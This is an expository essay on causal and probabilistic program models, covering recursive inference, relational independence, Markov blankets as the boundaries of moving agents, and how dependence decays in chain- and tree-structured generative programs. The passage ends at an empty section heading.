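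Pfeffer describes one way to calculate such probabilities in his work on IBAL. Consider a gene that has a 10% chance of being a new mutation, with 30% of new mutations being of type A. Otherwise it is a copy of the parent's gene, which arose by the same rule:

```
def gene():
    if flip(0.1):  return flip(0.3)    # true means type A
    return gene()
```

At level 0, every result has probability zero. At each later level, we apply the program's rules once, using the previous level's probabilities for the inner call. Level 1 gives type A a probability of 3% and the other types together 7%, leaving 90% unassigned. By level 10, type A has 19.5% and the other types have 45.6%, so the true probability of type A must lie between 19.5% and 54.4%. By level 50, it must lie between 29.8% and 30.4%, and the limit is 30%.

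Stopping early therefore gives an approximate answer with a known error. The calculation doesn't need to reach a first ancestor, because mutations gradually make distant ancestors irrelevant. Without mutations, 100% would remain unassigned at every level, and any frequency of type A would be consistent with the rule, as in Peters and Halpern's endless chain of equal variables. Pfeffer's limit is meant for programs that stop with probability one.

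No method can calculate exact answers for every recursive model, because the problem is undecidable in general, as Pless and Luger (2001) note in *Toward General Analysis of Recursive Probability Models*. They describe Pfeffer and Koller's framework as based on approximate inference. Pless and Luger's own method gives exact answers by rewriting a program step by step until only a list of results and probabilities remains, but some programs never reach that point.

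The interface can still be small when the graph is infinite. In the gene program, the child's gene is independent of all earlier ancestors given the parent's gene, so the interface between the child and those ancestors is a single variable. Each call to `gene` creates a separate line of ancestors, so to model two siblings, a modeller would have to compute the mother's gene once and pass it to both children.

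### Film stars and co-stars

When instances have overlapping relationships, applying d-separation to the diagram of classes can give wrong answers about which variables are independent. A user may try this to avoid writing out the unrolled graph.

Suppose actors' popularity affects the success of their films, and the success of films affects the studio's revenue. The class diagram is a chain, Popularity → Success → Revenue, so an actor's popularity seems to be independent of revenue once we know how successful the actor's films were.

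Now suppose a studio makes two films. Ann and Ben star in Film 1, and Ben alone stars in Film 2. Each actor is popular with probability one half, and a film succeeds exactly when at least one of its stars is popular. Revenue is the number of successful films. We learn that Film 1, Ann's only film, succeeded. If Ann is unpopular, Ben must be popular, so Film 2 also succeeded and revenue is 2. If Ann is popular, Ben's popularity is still a coin flip, and revenue is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Ann's popularity therefore does tell us something about revenue, through this path:

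```
Ann's popularity → Film 1's success ← Ben's popularity
Ben's popularity → Film 2's success → studio's revenue
```

Film 1's success is a collider, so knowing it opens the path through Ben. The class diagram can't show this path because it has only one node for all actors' popularity and one for all films' success.

*Reasoning about Independence in Probabilistic Models of Relational Data* (Maier and colleagues, 2013) repairs this with an abstract ground graph ("ground graph" is the paper's term for an unrolled graph). Its nodes describe groups of variables from the perspective of one kind of object. From an actor's perspective, there are nodes for the actor's own popularity, the success of the actor's films, the popularity of co-stars, the success of the co-stars' other films, and so on up to a chosen number of steps. An arrow connects two nodes if, in some possible set of actors and films,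 a variable in one group would depend on a variable in the other.

*A Sound and Complete Algorithm for Learning Causal Models from Relational Data* (2013) gives a small model of actors and movies in which one rule produces two arrows. If the rule is that popularity affects success, one arrow runs from an actor's own popularity to the success of the actor's films, and the other runs from the co-stars' popularity to the success of the same films. In this graph, Ben appears as a co-star, and the collider is visible where the two arrows meet at the films' success.

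Different chains of relationships can lead to the same film, so two nodes may partly describe the same variables. The abstract graph includes extra nodes for these overlaps, and a query must take them into account. As *Identifying Independence in Relational Models* (2012) points out, the graph doesn't grow with the number of actors and films. Answering a query takes time proportional to the number of arrows in the abstract graph, so a larger database doesn't make it slower.

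Maier and colleagues prove that d-separation in the abstract graph is sound, meaning that any separation it finds holds in every unrolled graph. They also claim that it is complete, meaning that it finds every separation shared by all the unrolled graphs. A particular database may have additional separations. For example, if Ann has no co-stars, the path through Ben doesn't exist, but the abstract graph still includes it because some other actor might have co-stars.

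Sanghack Lee and Vasant Honavar disputed the proof in 2015. They showed that the original definition didn't represent all unrolled graphs correctly, and they corrected it. They also found that even with the correction, the abstract graph can miss independencies that hold in every unrolled graph. Missing an independence is less serious than asserting a false one, because the user does extra calculation but doesn't reach a wrong conclusion.

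One can therefore find independencies from a template without unrolling it, if one accepts missing some. This doesn't conflict with Icard's proof that no method can find the arrows of every program, because a relational model lists its possible dependencies in advance, whereas in a general program they depend on what the code computes.

### Independence as a type

A compiler can make a similarly cautious check on program code. Programming languages use types to catch errors before a program runs, such as multiplying a number by a name. *Conditional independence by typing* (Gorinova et al., 2020) uses types to certify that variables are independent.

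The method relies on the fact that X and Y are independent given Z exactly when their joint probability splits into two factors, neither of which contains both X and Y:

```
P(x, y, z) = g(x, z) × h(y, z)
```

*Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) states the result for variables at three levels. If a program passes the type check, its variables at level 2 are independent of those at level 3 given those at level 1. The proof splits the program into three smaller programs that together have the same meaning as the original, and their probabilities give the two factors.

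In the sprinkler model, we can put the season at level 1, rain at level 2 and the sprinkler at level 3. The probability of rain uses levels 1 and 2, and the probability of the sprinkler uses levels 1 and 3, so rain and the sprinkler are independent given the season. If the program also records that the pavement is wet, it needs a factor that contains both rain and the sprinkler. This factor doesn't fit in either group, so the check fails. This is correct because the wet pavement is a collider.

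The check can also fail when the variables are independent. Suppose a program contains a factor of 1 + 0 × rain × sprinkler. The factor is always 1, but a check based only on which variables the code mentions will reject it. A modeller who wants the certificate has to rewrite the line, even though this doesn't change the distribution.

### Moving the interface

Koller and Pfeffer could have divided the car differently, by putting the brakes and tires into one part or listing the engine's variables directly in the class for cars. Either change would move an interface without changing the model's predictions. Koller and Pfeffer prove that an object-oriented network has the same distribution as the flat network we get by ignoring the grouping. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to find the boundaries of real things in the text of a program, because programmers routinely merge and split subroutines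 without changing what the program describes.

The separation property doesn't help us choose between divisions. Its proof uses only the fact that an object is a set of variables, so any set of nodes in a causal graph has an interface that separates it from the rest. What varies is the size of the interface. We could divide the gates of Wentworth's 32-digit adder in two ways:

- We could make each column a part, as he does, so that only a carry passes from one column to the next.
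- We could instead put everything that helps compute the carries into one part and the remaining gates, which produce the digits of the sum, into another. Each of the 32 columns would then pass the result of its first XOR gate from one part to the other, and 31 carries would cross as well.

Both divisions describe the same gates with the same noise, but the carry between two columns has two possible values, while the 63 variables between the carry part and the sum part have 2^63 combinations of values.

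An interface should be measured by the number of combinations of values its variables can take, not by the number of variables, which depends on notation. Jaeger points out in *Complex probabilistic modeling with recursive relational Bayesian networks* that yes/no variables can encode a variable with more values. Replacing one eight-valued variable with three yes/no variables triples the number of variables in the interface but leaves the number of possible combinations at eight.

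Koller and Pfeffer's theorem on the running time of inference gives one reason to prefer narrow interfaces, since wide ones tend to make inference slower. However, the theorem gives the running time for a division already chosen and doesn't show how to find the best one. Koller and Pfeffer expect interfaces to be small if the division follows the way influences in the domain are localised, but they don't prove it. A division that makes inference fast also needn't follow the edges of physical things.

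Frequent reuse may favour a different division. The adder uses the NAND template 352 times and the column template 32 times. Dividing the circuit into gates allows more reuse, but dividing it into columns makes it easier to see how the circuit adds. We can use both levels, as Wentworth does, but then we can't tell from reuse alone which one marks the boundary. Pless and Luger remove a smaller arbitrary choice by replacing variable names with numbers, so functions that differ only in those names become identical and can share stored results. Two programs for the same model would still look different if they divided it into functions differently.

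Moving an interface doesn't change any variable or arrow, so the effect of do() on any single variable stays the same. Interventions therefore can't settle where the interface belongs. They can only rule out divisions that omit something. For example, Koller and Pfeffer allow a user to replace a car with a simplified version that has the same inputs, outputs and probabilities but no hidden attributes. This version gives the right answers about everything outside the car, but it can't show what would happen if somebody repaired the brakes.

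Changes to a template are more informative. Suppose a manufacturer recalls all cars of one type and fits better brakes. One edit describes the recall if these cars share a brake template that no other vehicle uses, but if lorries use it too, the edit wrongly changes their brakes as well. Parts whose mechanisms change together should therefore share a template, and those that can change separately should have their own. Whether mechanisms change together is a fact about the world that a modeller could check, but it determines only which instances share a rule. The recall edit works equally well whether the rule for brakes has its own class or is one line in the class for cars.

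## An agent that moves: Markov blankets without fixed places

Koller and Pfeffer's car has the same interface wherever it drives, because the model has variables for its brakes and speed but not for the places it passes through. Models of physics usually have variables for places at particular moments instead, so a car is a pattern that appears in some variables now and in others later. The variables that separate the pattern from its surroundings therefore change as it moves.

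In November 2023, Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that, for this reason, Markov blankets can't mark the boundaries of agents. Demski withdrew the argument after John Wentworth replied, but they didn't settle what should replace it.

### A grasshopper and three cells

Eisenstat starts with a causal graph of the world and looks for a Markov blanket, a set of nodes that separates the agent from everything else. Finding one is easy if the agent stays still or moves in a known direction at a known speed, because we can list in advance the places it will occupy. But almost anything we would call an agent reacts to what it perceives, so its path depends on things the model leaves uncertain. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* describes a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions. A blanket around both paths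 includes empty air, and a blanket around only the places the grasshopper is certain to occupy no longer contains it after it hops.

A small example shows the same thing. An agent stands in the middle of three cells and carries a private bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It sees a light that is equally likely to be on or off, and steps right if the light is on and left if it is off. There are four equally likely outcomes:

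```
light   bit   left cell   middle cell   right cell
off     0     agent, 0    empty         empty
off     1     agent, 1    empty         empty
on      0     empty       empty         agent, 0
on      1     empty       empty         agent, 1
```

Each outer cell holds the agent half the time. A boundary around the right cell alone misses the agent whenever the light is off. A boundary around both outer cells always contains the agent, but also an empty cell. On a longer row, the agent could be in any of 11 cells after ten steps, so the smallest region certain to contain it includes ten empty cells.

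Finding out which way the agent went doesn't help us identify its blanket. A blanket describes which variables would be informative about which others, so it applies to a model in which some values are still unknown. Once we know every value, no variable can add information, and any set of nodes is trivially a blanket. The argument also doesn't depend on perception, since a leaf in an unpredictable wind has no fixed set of nodes either.

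Demski saw that we could keep using nodes by giving the agent its own node for each moment, wherever it is. But anyone who can draw that graph has already identified the agent and doesn't need a Markov blanket to find it.

### Blankets that aren't places

Wentworth replied that the argument applies only to structural blankets. A variable that screens off the inside without cutting the graph, like the weather log in the sprinkler example, is also a blanket, and such a variable can be a function of many nodes. In the three cells, "the bit the agent carries" is such a function:

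```
bit = the bit in the left cell   if the left cell is occupied
      the bit in the right cell  otherwise
```

It has a definite value in all four outcomes, although no single cell always holds it.

For a blanket of this kind, suppose the agent wears a lamp that shows its private bit correctly 90% of the time. An observer outside the row writes down what the lamp shows, also correctly 90% of the time. The note matches the private bit 82% of the time, but once we know what the lamp shows, the note gives no further information about the bit. "What the agent's lamp shows" therefore separates the inside of the agent from the note, whichever cell the agent is in. If every cell had separate nodes for the bit and the lamp, a structural blanket would need the lamp nodes of both outer cells, one of which is always blank.

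If the agent remembers whether the light was on, the lamp alone is no longer enough to form the blanket. The agent's memory then matches the side it went to, which is visible from outside, so the blanket must also include the agent's position.

Wentworth thought the simplest version of his proposal was missing something about the agent's location. He argued that we can't know which function of the variables is the blanket without knowing where the agent will be, and that if we know the function, we presumably know where the agent is. Demski disagreed, arguing that someone could know that the temperature and lighting at an agent's skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

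The three-cell example supports Demski on this, because the function finds the occupied cell as part of the calculation. However, the function works only because nothing but the agent ever occupies a cell. If a cell might contain a stone with a 0 painted on it, the function would have to distinguish agents from stones. We therefore need a rule for recognising the agent, even though we don't need to know where it is.

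Demski marked his post as no longer endorsed, explaining that it had needlessly assumed a blanket must fit neatly into a causal model. He reported that Eisenstat was somewhat satisfied with Wentworth's reply but thought it raised further questions. A blanket built from the nodes of a causal graph has useful properties that an arbitrary random variable may lack.

### Setting a variable that has no node

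Demski guessed that the most important of these properties were causal. An agent has inputs and outputs, and in a causal graph the arrows show which is which. A function of several nodes has no arrows of its own, and an ordinary do() can only set nodes.

Suppose the light is on and the agent has gone right with a 0. We could carry out do(bit = 1) either by changing the right cell from "agent, 0" to "agent, 1", or by emptying the right cell and putting an agent with a 1 in the left cell. Both make the bit 1, but if a pressure plate in the right cell holds a door open, the door stays open in the first case and closes in the second. So what would happen if the bit were 1 depends on which change we make.

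A participant in the discussion suggested adding a second, high-level causal model, with a map that translates the states of the low-level model into it. The map has to translate interventions consistently too. For the three cells, the high-level model could be:

```
Position = right if Light is on, otherwise left
Bit      = a fair coin flip
Lamp     = a noisy copy of Bit
Note     = a noisy copy of Lamp
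```

This model has arrows again, with the light as an input to the agent and the lamp as an output. At the low level, do(Bit = 1) means writing a 1 into whichever cell the agent enters and changing nothing else. The definition in *Causal Abstraction* allows this, although it isn't an ordinary do() because it depends on where the agent goes. Each outer cell keeps its old rule, except that it sets an arriving agent's bit to 1.

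We can test the map by intervening on the cells, translating the result, and comparing it with what the high-level model predicts for the same intervention. If the two agree for every intervention we care about, the high-level arrows are justified. But this agreement doesn't show that the map has picked out an agent. "The outer cell that stays empty" also follows an exact rule, since it is the left cell when the light is on and the right cell when the light is off, but we wouldn't call it an agent.

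### Critch's boundaries

Demski had aimed his argument mainly at Andrew Critch, who wanted a definition of boundaries that distinguishes inputs from outputs. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch divides the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts:

- The viscera, V, are the inside of the system.
- The active boundary, A, is the part of the boundary that the inside mainly controls.
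- The passive boundary, P, is the part that the outside mainly controls.
- The environment, E, is everything else.

Each part is a function of the world's state and needn't be a fixed region of space. In the three-cell example, we could count the private bit as V, the lamp and the agent's next step as A, what the agent sees of the light as P, and everything else, including the agent's position, as E.

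Critch then measures how much information bypasses the boundary from one moment to the next. In the following formulas, I(X ; Y | Z) is the amount of information that X and Y give about each other when Z is already known, and a prime marks the next moment:

```
infiltration = I(V', A' ; E | V, A, P)
exfiltration = I(P', E' ; V | A, P, E)
```

Both are zero for a perfect boundary. Suppose a stray magnetic field turns on unpredictably and flips the agent's private bit whenever it does. If the field is on half the time, infiltration is one bit per step. If the field is on 1% of the time, infiltration is about 0.08 bits per step, and the agent still has an approximate boundary. Critch combines the values for different steps, for example by averaging them or taking the largest.

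These measures also handle the agent's memory of the light. The memory matches the agent's position, so the lamp alone couldn't make the inside and the outside independent. But what the agent remembers next depends only on what it remembers and sees now, so infiltration is zero. Critch asks whether the outside affects the inside without going through the boundary, so a match left over from the past doesn't count as a breach.

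Low leakage isn't enough to identify an agent. If we count the whole world as the boundary, both measures are zero because the viscera and the environment are empty. The measures also depend on which histories the model considers possible. For example, an unshielded bit has a perfect boundary in a model without magnets.

Critch therefore also requires the boundary and viscera together to carry out a decision-making process that keeps the arrangement going. A decision rule in his sense uses only V, A and P to predict the next V and A, so it can describe the system exactly only if there is no infiltration. We can search for arrangements that meet these conditions without naming the agent in advance, but there are far too many candidates to try them all. A world with just ten yes/no variables has 1,024 states, and so 2^1024 possible yes/no functions of its state.

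### Arrows with conditions

Programs suggest another way to let a boundary move. *Approximate Inference for Infinite Contingent Bayesian Networks* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced graphs in which each arrow is labelled with the condition under which it is active. *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which a radar detects an aircraft that may be a helicopter or a plane. The length of a helicopter's rotor affects whether a characteristic flash appears in the radar signal. Planes sometimes produce a flash too, but they have no rotor, so the arrow from rotor length to flash is active only if the aircraft is a helicopter.

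Each variable in such a network has a decision tree. The value of the first parent in the tree determines which parent to check next, and so on until a branch ends in a probability distribution. The active parents in a given case are the ones checked along the way.

The labels can make a graph manageable even when it has cycles or variables with infinitely many parents. A chapter by Milch and Russell describes a list of citations to an unknown number of publications. A citation's title could depend on the title of any publication, so it has infinitely many possible parents. In any one case, it has only two active parents, which are the variable for which publication it cites and the title of that publication. The graph can also have cycles, because either of two citations may have copied its title from the other. But if a citation can only copy from an earlier one, at most one of the arrows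 between them is active in any possible case. Milch and Russell prove that a model defines exactly one probability distribution if, in every case it allows, the variables can be listed so that each comes after its active parents.

For the three cells, with "Middle" for the contents of the middle cell before the step, and "Left" and "Right" for those of the outer cells after it, the arrows are:

```
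Light  → Left     always active
Light  → Right    always active
Middle → Left     active if Light is off
Middle → Right    active if Light is on
```

When the light is on, a boundary around Middle and Right contains the agent before and after its step and no empty cell. When the light is off, a boundary around Middle and Left does the same. Eisenstat's argument doesn't rule this out, because the set of nodes now depends on the light. The boundary would be trivial if we knew everything, but knowing the light still leaves the agent's bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, so we can still ask what is informative about it.

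The labels depend partly on how the program looks things up. Suppose the program that produces the observer's note checks the left cell first, and checks the right cell only if the left one is empty. The arrow from the left cell to the note is then always active, even when the agent is on the right. If the program instead checks the light first, that arrow is active only when the light is off. Both programs give the same probabilities, so rewriting a model can change its active arrows without changing its predictions, just as it can change the interfaces of classes.

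Calculations also have to account for the changing arrows. One common method starts with a complete guess and repeatedly revises one variable at a time. Suppose the current guess is that a plane caused the flash. Switching to a helicopter requires a rotor length, but any rotor length generated while the guess is still a plane will be "none", which is impossible for a helicopter, so the algorithm never switches. Arora and colleagues avoid this by first removing the variables that matter only for some types of aircraft, then generating new ones separately for each type. An algorithm that switched the light from on to off but left the agent in the right cell would have the same problem.

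### A pointer to the agent

A program can also keep track of the agent with a pointer, a variable whose value says where to find something else. On an endless row of cells numbered by x, with a new light at each time t, this could look as follows:

```
here[t+1]    = here[t] + 1 if light[t] else here[t] - 1
cell[t+1, x] = cell[t, here[t]]  if x == here[t+1]
               empty             if x == here[t]
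               cell[t, x]        otherwise
```

The expression `cell[t, here[t]]` always gives the contents of the agent's cell, even though it refers to different nodes of the unrolled graph in different runs. Similarly, Milch and Russell refer to the title of whichever publication a citation cites, and Trace lets a program compute the name of the value it needs. We can now describe the agent's blanket as "the lamp at `here`" without listing the 11 cells where the agent might be after ten steps.

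A reader of the grasshopper argument similarly recommended treating position as a property of the grasshopper, rather than the grasshopper as a property of places. Another asked how a system would find such properties in the first place.

The program above doesn't answer that question, because its author put the agent in by writing `here`. We can write a program with no pointer:

```
cell[t+1, x] = cell[t, x-1] if light[t] else cell[t, x+1]
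```

Every cell copies its left neighbour when the light is on and its right neighbour when the light is off. If the row contains nothing except the agent, this program produces the same history as the first. Its arrows also have conditions, but these are the same along the whole row. When the light is on, the arrow from every cell to its right neighbour is active, even between empty cells, so the labels don't identify the agent.

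We can tell the two programs apart by an intervention. If we put a stone in the row, out of the agent's way, it stays where it is in the first program but moves along with the agent in the second. An experiment could therefore support the claim that the agent moves by itself. The pointer and the labelled arrows let us state a hypothesis about what the agent is, though they don't identify the agent for us. We can test that hypothesis by interfering with the things around the agent.

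### A glider and its surroundings

The rules of the Game of Life contain no pointers, but they produce moving patterns. The best known is the glider, which has five live cells in a 3 × 3 box. According to *Glider*, an entry in a wiki about the game, it returns to the same shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. If a glider is alone on the grid and we know where it starts, we can list the cells it will occupy, so a fixed set of nodes can follow it. We can't list those cells in advance if something unknown may lie in its path.

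It isn't obvious which cells belong to the glider, even at a single moment. Dead cells matter too, because they can come to life. The contents of the glider's box at the next step depend on a 5 × 5 square, which has five live cells and 20 dead ones when the glider is alone. In one phase of its cycle, adding a live cell at one corner of this square doesn't change the box at the next step, but adding one at the opposite corner gives the box a sixth live cell. We could draw the boundary around the five live cells, the box, or everything that can affect the box at the next step.

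Randall Beer uses the glider to study autopoiesis, the idea of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela that a living thing is a system that keeps producing its own parts and boundary. He began this work in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, he sorts the possible disturbances to a glider by whether they destroy it, and records how the glider reacts to each one it survives. The glider's boundary thus has inputs, even though it has no fixed place.

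The environment has inputs too, because the glider changes the cells around it. *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) treats the glider and its environment as separate systems that influence each other. For small enough grids, Beer works out graphs of how each responds to the other. A possible life of the glider must fit both graphs, since the environment can only disturb the glider in ways that the environment's own rules and the glider's influence allow. From these constraints he derives the complete set of possible lives.

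Beer starts with a pattern he already knows, the glider. A computer could find gliders without a description of them by searching for any pattern that reappears elsewhere after some number of steps. This rule would also find every other travelling pattern in the Game of Life, and it would miss an agent that never returns to the same shape. Critch's condition about decision-making is meant for such agents, but it is much harder to check.

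### Boundaries in the model and in the world

Even a rule that found a blanket automatically might not find the edge of a real thing. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* makes this point about the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who uses Markov blankets in a general theory of how living systems maintain themselves. Jelle Bruineberg and his co-authors distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are part of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries between a system and its surroundings. The mathematics of conditional independence justifies only Pearl blankets. Inferring a real boundary from one requires further assumptions about the system, and the philosophical argument for the boundary rests mostly on those assumptions.

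In the row of cells, we can draw a boundary around the agent, around its private bit alone, or around the gap it leaves, all with the same four outcomes. Independence doesn't determine which boundary to choose. The experiment with the stone provides some evidence about which things in the world move together, but treating those things as one object is a further assumption.

The philosopher Andy Clark is less troubled by several boundaries. In 2017 he replied to Jakob Hohwy, who had argued that putting a Markov blanket around the agent conflicts with the view that the mind extends into the body and its surroundings. Clark answered that, in living things, the Markov property picks out neither a unique boundary nor one that stays in place. For example, when someone feels their way with a stick, we could draw one boundary at the hand and another at the tip of the stick, and the second disappears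 when they put the stick down.

Clark's position fits pointers and labelled arrows well, because both let a boundary move or change during a run. But if the hand and the tip of the stick both give good blankets, conditional independence can't be a reason to say that the person ends at one rather than the other.

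## Three generated worlds: how far apart two variables are

We can measure how far apart two variables are by counting the boundaries between them. We could also count the arrows between them or the calls that separate them in the program, or measure how much we learn about one by observing the other. In a world generated by a program, these measures can give very different results.

Three small programs, invented for illustration, show how. All the figures for them follow from the code. Each program produces a row of 1,024 values, each +1 or −1. The function fair() returns +1 or −1 with equal probability, and copy(b) returns b 90% of the time and −b otherwise.

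```
Chain:  bit[1] = fair()
        for t from 2 to 1024:  bit[t] = copy(bit[t-1])

Tree:   def tree(b, depth):
            if depth == 0:  return [b]
            return tree(copy(b), depth-1) + tree(copy(b), depth-1)
        leaves = tree(fair(), 10)

Coin:   bias = uniform(0, 1)
        for t from 1 to 1024:
            flip[t] = +1 if random() < bias else -1
```

In the chain, each bit is a noisy copy of the one before. In the tree, the subroutine makes two noisy copies of its bit and calls itself on each, producing a row of 1,024 leaves after ten rounds. The third program flips the same coin 1,024 times. The coin has an unknown bias, equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

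Every value in the three rows is +1 half the time, so the correlation between two values is the probability that they agree minus the probability that they differ. One noisy copy gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and each further copy multiplies the correlation by 0.8. The two ends of the chain are 1,023 copies apart, so their correlation is about 10^−99.

The first and last leaves of the tree have only the top bit in common, and each is ten copies below it, so their correlation is 0.8^20, or about 0.012. The 512th and 513th leaves are next to each other, but they also share only the top bit, so their correlation is the same. The 511th and 512th leaves are copied directly from the same bit, so their correlation is 0.8^2, or 0.64.

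Two flips of a coin with bias p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaged over all biases this is 2/3, so the correlation is 1/3. The correlation is the same for neighbouring flips as for the first and last, and it disappears once we know the bias.

### Arrows, blankets and calls

Here are the candidate distances for four pairs of values:

| | Chain: first and last | Tree: first and last | Tree: middle two | Coin: first and last |
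|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places apart in the row | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |
| Arrows between them | 1,023 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Successive blankets between them | 1,022 | 19 | 19 | 1 |
| Calls up to the nearest common caller | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Correlation | 10^−99 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.33 |
| Mutual information in bits | 4 × 10^−199 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.08 |

Places in the row are clearly a bad guide to dependence, at least in the tree. Arrows do better, but they need some care. In the sprinkler model, rain and the sprinkler are two arrows apart by way of the wet pavement, which is a collider and so carries no dependence until somebody looks at it. The physicists Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, avoid this problem with a "causal distance" that only counts paths through a common ancestor:

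```
distance(X, Y) = smallest value, over all common ancestors A, of
                 (arrows from A down to X) + (arrows from A down to Y)
```

A variable counts as its own ancestor here, so the causal distance between two bits in the chain is the number of steps between them. Two variables with no common ancestor have no finite distance, which is right because they are independent.

In the three programs, counting blankets adds nothing to counting arrows. A path with 20 arrows passes through 19 variables, and every blanket between its ends must contain at least one of them. So at most 19 blankets fit without overlapping, and this maximum is reached because each of the 19 variables is a blanket by itself. Blankets are more useful when we ask what each one carries.

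The number of calls between two variables depends on how the loops are written, and we could rewrite both the chain and the tree without changing any probabilities. If we wrote the chain as a subroutine that makes one bit and then calls itself to make the rest, its ends would be about a thousand calls apart instead of sharing a caller. If we wrote the tree without recursion, by numbering its bits from 1 to 2,047 and letting each one copy the bit with half its number, rounded down, all the leaves would share a caller one level up.

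Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces our uncertainty about the other. Neighbours in the chain share 0.53 bits. For two fair bits with a small correlation r, mutual information is about 0.72 × r² bits, so halving the correlation cuts it to about a quarter. The outer leaves of the tree are dependent, but an observer would have to run the program about 30,000 times to distinguish that dependence from chance by two standard errors.

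### Why the tree beats the chain

Lin and Tegmark proved that this difference between chains and trees is general. In a Markov chain, each state depends only on the one before it. If the chain has finitely many states, can get from any state to any other, and doesn't cycle with a fixed period, then the mutual information between two points falls exponentially with their separation. The rate depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities, which is 0.8 for our chain. The same holds if we see only noisy signals of the states.

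They compared this with a simple recursive grammar, which starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces every symbol with q new ones whose probabilities depend on the symbol they replace. Two symbols d places apart typically have their nearest common ancestor about log_q(d) levels up, so their causal distance is about 2 × log_q(d). Dependence still falls exponentially with causal distance, but causal distance grows only logarithmically with separation, so dependence falls as a power of the separation.

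In our tree, doubling the separation between two leaves adds two arrows to the path between them. The average correlation between leaves is 0.47 at 1 place apart, 0.08 at 16 and 0.016 at 256. In the chain, the correlations at the same separations are 0.8, 0.028 and about 10^−25. On average, values are more closely related in the chain when they are up to nine places apart, and in the tree when they are further apart.

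Lin and Tegmark also simulated a tree with the same branching and flip rate, and its dependence fell as they had calculated. Their calculation uses a simpler quantity than mutual information, which they call rational mutual information. As dependence weakens, rational mutual information approaches twice the mutual information, not the same value as they say, but a constant factor doesn't change how fast either falls.

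They found roughly power-law decay in English and French text, in a partita by Bach and in a human chromosome, which suggests that a small Markov chain is the wrong model for any of these. A chain could work if each state included the last thousand symbols, but even with a four-letter alphabet, its table would need more than 10^602 entries. A few lines of recursion can produce the same long-range dependence, because they connect distant symbols by short paths through variables that never appear in the row.

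For causal graphs in general, Lin and Tegmark have only an approximation. They assume that the shortest path through a common ancestor accounts for most of the dependence between two variables, since longer paths are exponentially weaker. This assumption can fail if the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. That can't happen in our tree, which has only one path between any two leaves, but many physical models have a large number of paths between variables.

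### What gets through many blankets

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which children whisper a message along a line, describes what information survives a long series of blankets. Let M0 be the original message, and let M1, M2 and so on be successive blankets, each of which separates everything before it from everything after. The information Mn carries about M0 can't increase as n grows, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off.

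The theorem describes what is left when it does. Suppose that M8 carries exactly as much information about M0 as M7 did. Then someone who reads M8 must end up with the same beliefs about M0 as someone who reads M7, whichever pair of messages occurred. We can therefore calculate those beliefs from either message alone and always get the same result. In symbols, there are functions f7 and f8 with f7(M7) = f8(M8). Over a long distance, only quantities that pass unchanged from blanket to blanket in this way can carry information. Wentworth's example is a box of gas, where collisions soon scramble the positions of the molecules but don't change the energy or the number of molecules.

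One reader thought this close to a tautology. Another objected that people often lose a message and get it back, for instance by asking the speaker to repeat it. But the speaker's memory held the message in the meantime, so a complete blanket has to include that memory. The theorem still holds, though the blankets can be much larger than the line of whispers suggests.

In our chain, the mutual information falls to zero with distance, since each blanket is one bit and no part of it is copied exactly. We can also write the coin example as a line of messages, each consisting of the bias, copied without error, and a new flip. Lin and Tegmark allow for this exception. If there are finitely many possible biases, the messages form a Markov chain that can never move from one bias to another, and in such a chain the mutual information can settle at a constant above zero.

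The tree looks like a counterexample. If each level of the tree is one blanket, then every bit in it is a noisy copy of a bit in the previous level, and no quantity passes exactly from one level to the next. Yet some information about the top bit survives at any depth. Mossel, in *Survey: Information flow on trees*, reviews work on this problem, which arose separately in genetics, communication theory and statistical physics. If each bit has b noisy copies and each copy flips with probability ε, a level continues to carry information about the top bit exactly when:

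```
b × (1 - 2ε)² > 1
```

For a binary tree, this means a flip rate below about 14.6%.

Adding up all the bits in a level shows where the condition comes from. The expected sum has the same sign as the top bit, and with a flip rate of 10% it is multiplied by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 at each level. If the bits in a level were independent, the random spread of their sum would be multiplied by only √2, or about 1.41, so the expected sum grows faster than this spread. With a flip rate of 20%, the expected sum is multiplied by 1.2 and grows more slowly than the spread.

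At depth 10, a single leaf has a correlation of 0.11 with the top bit, while the sum of all the leaves has a correlation of 0.68. At depth 100, the single leaf's correlation falls to about 2 × 10^−10, but the sum's is still 0.66. The middle two leaves in our row have a correlation of 0.012, but the sums of the left and right halves have a correlation of 0.30. Two regions can therefore be much closer to each other than any variable in one is to any variable in the other.

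The sum also reconciles the tree with the Telephone Theorem. If we divide each level's sum by 1.6 once for every level above it, the result changes less and less as we go down, typically by 0.17 between levels 9 and 10 and by about 0.001 between levels 49 and 50. The theorem requires exact agreement only in the limit, which this quantity provides. Wentworth makes the same point with pieces of string. If someone keeps replacing each piece with two new ones cut to match it, the average length settles down even though every cut is inexact. For string, this works however inaccurate the cuts are, because an error in length is added to the signal, whereas a flip shrinks the signal.

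Mossel reports that when bits flip with equal probability in both directions, no other method of guessing the top bit works at a flip rate where the sum fails. Some reasonable methods fail at lower rates. For example, biologists often reconstruct ancestors by choosing the internal values of the family tree that require the fewest changes, and on a binary tree this stops working at a flip rate of 12.5%. With other kinds of noise, the arrangement of the leaves may carry information about the top even when the number of leaves of each type does not, so an observer who keeps only those counts instead of the whole blanket may lose that information.

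### Influence one step at a time

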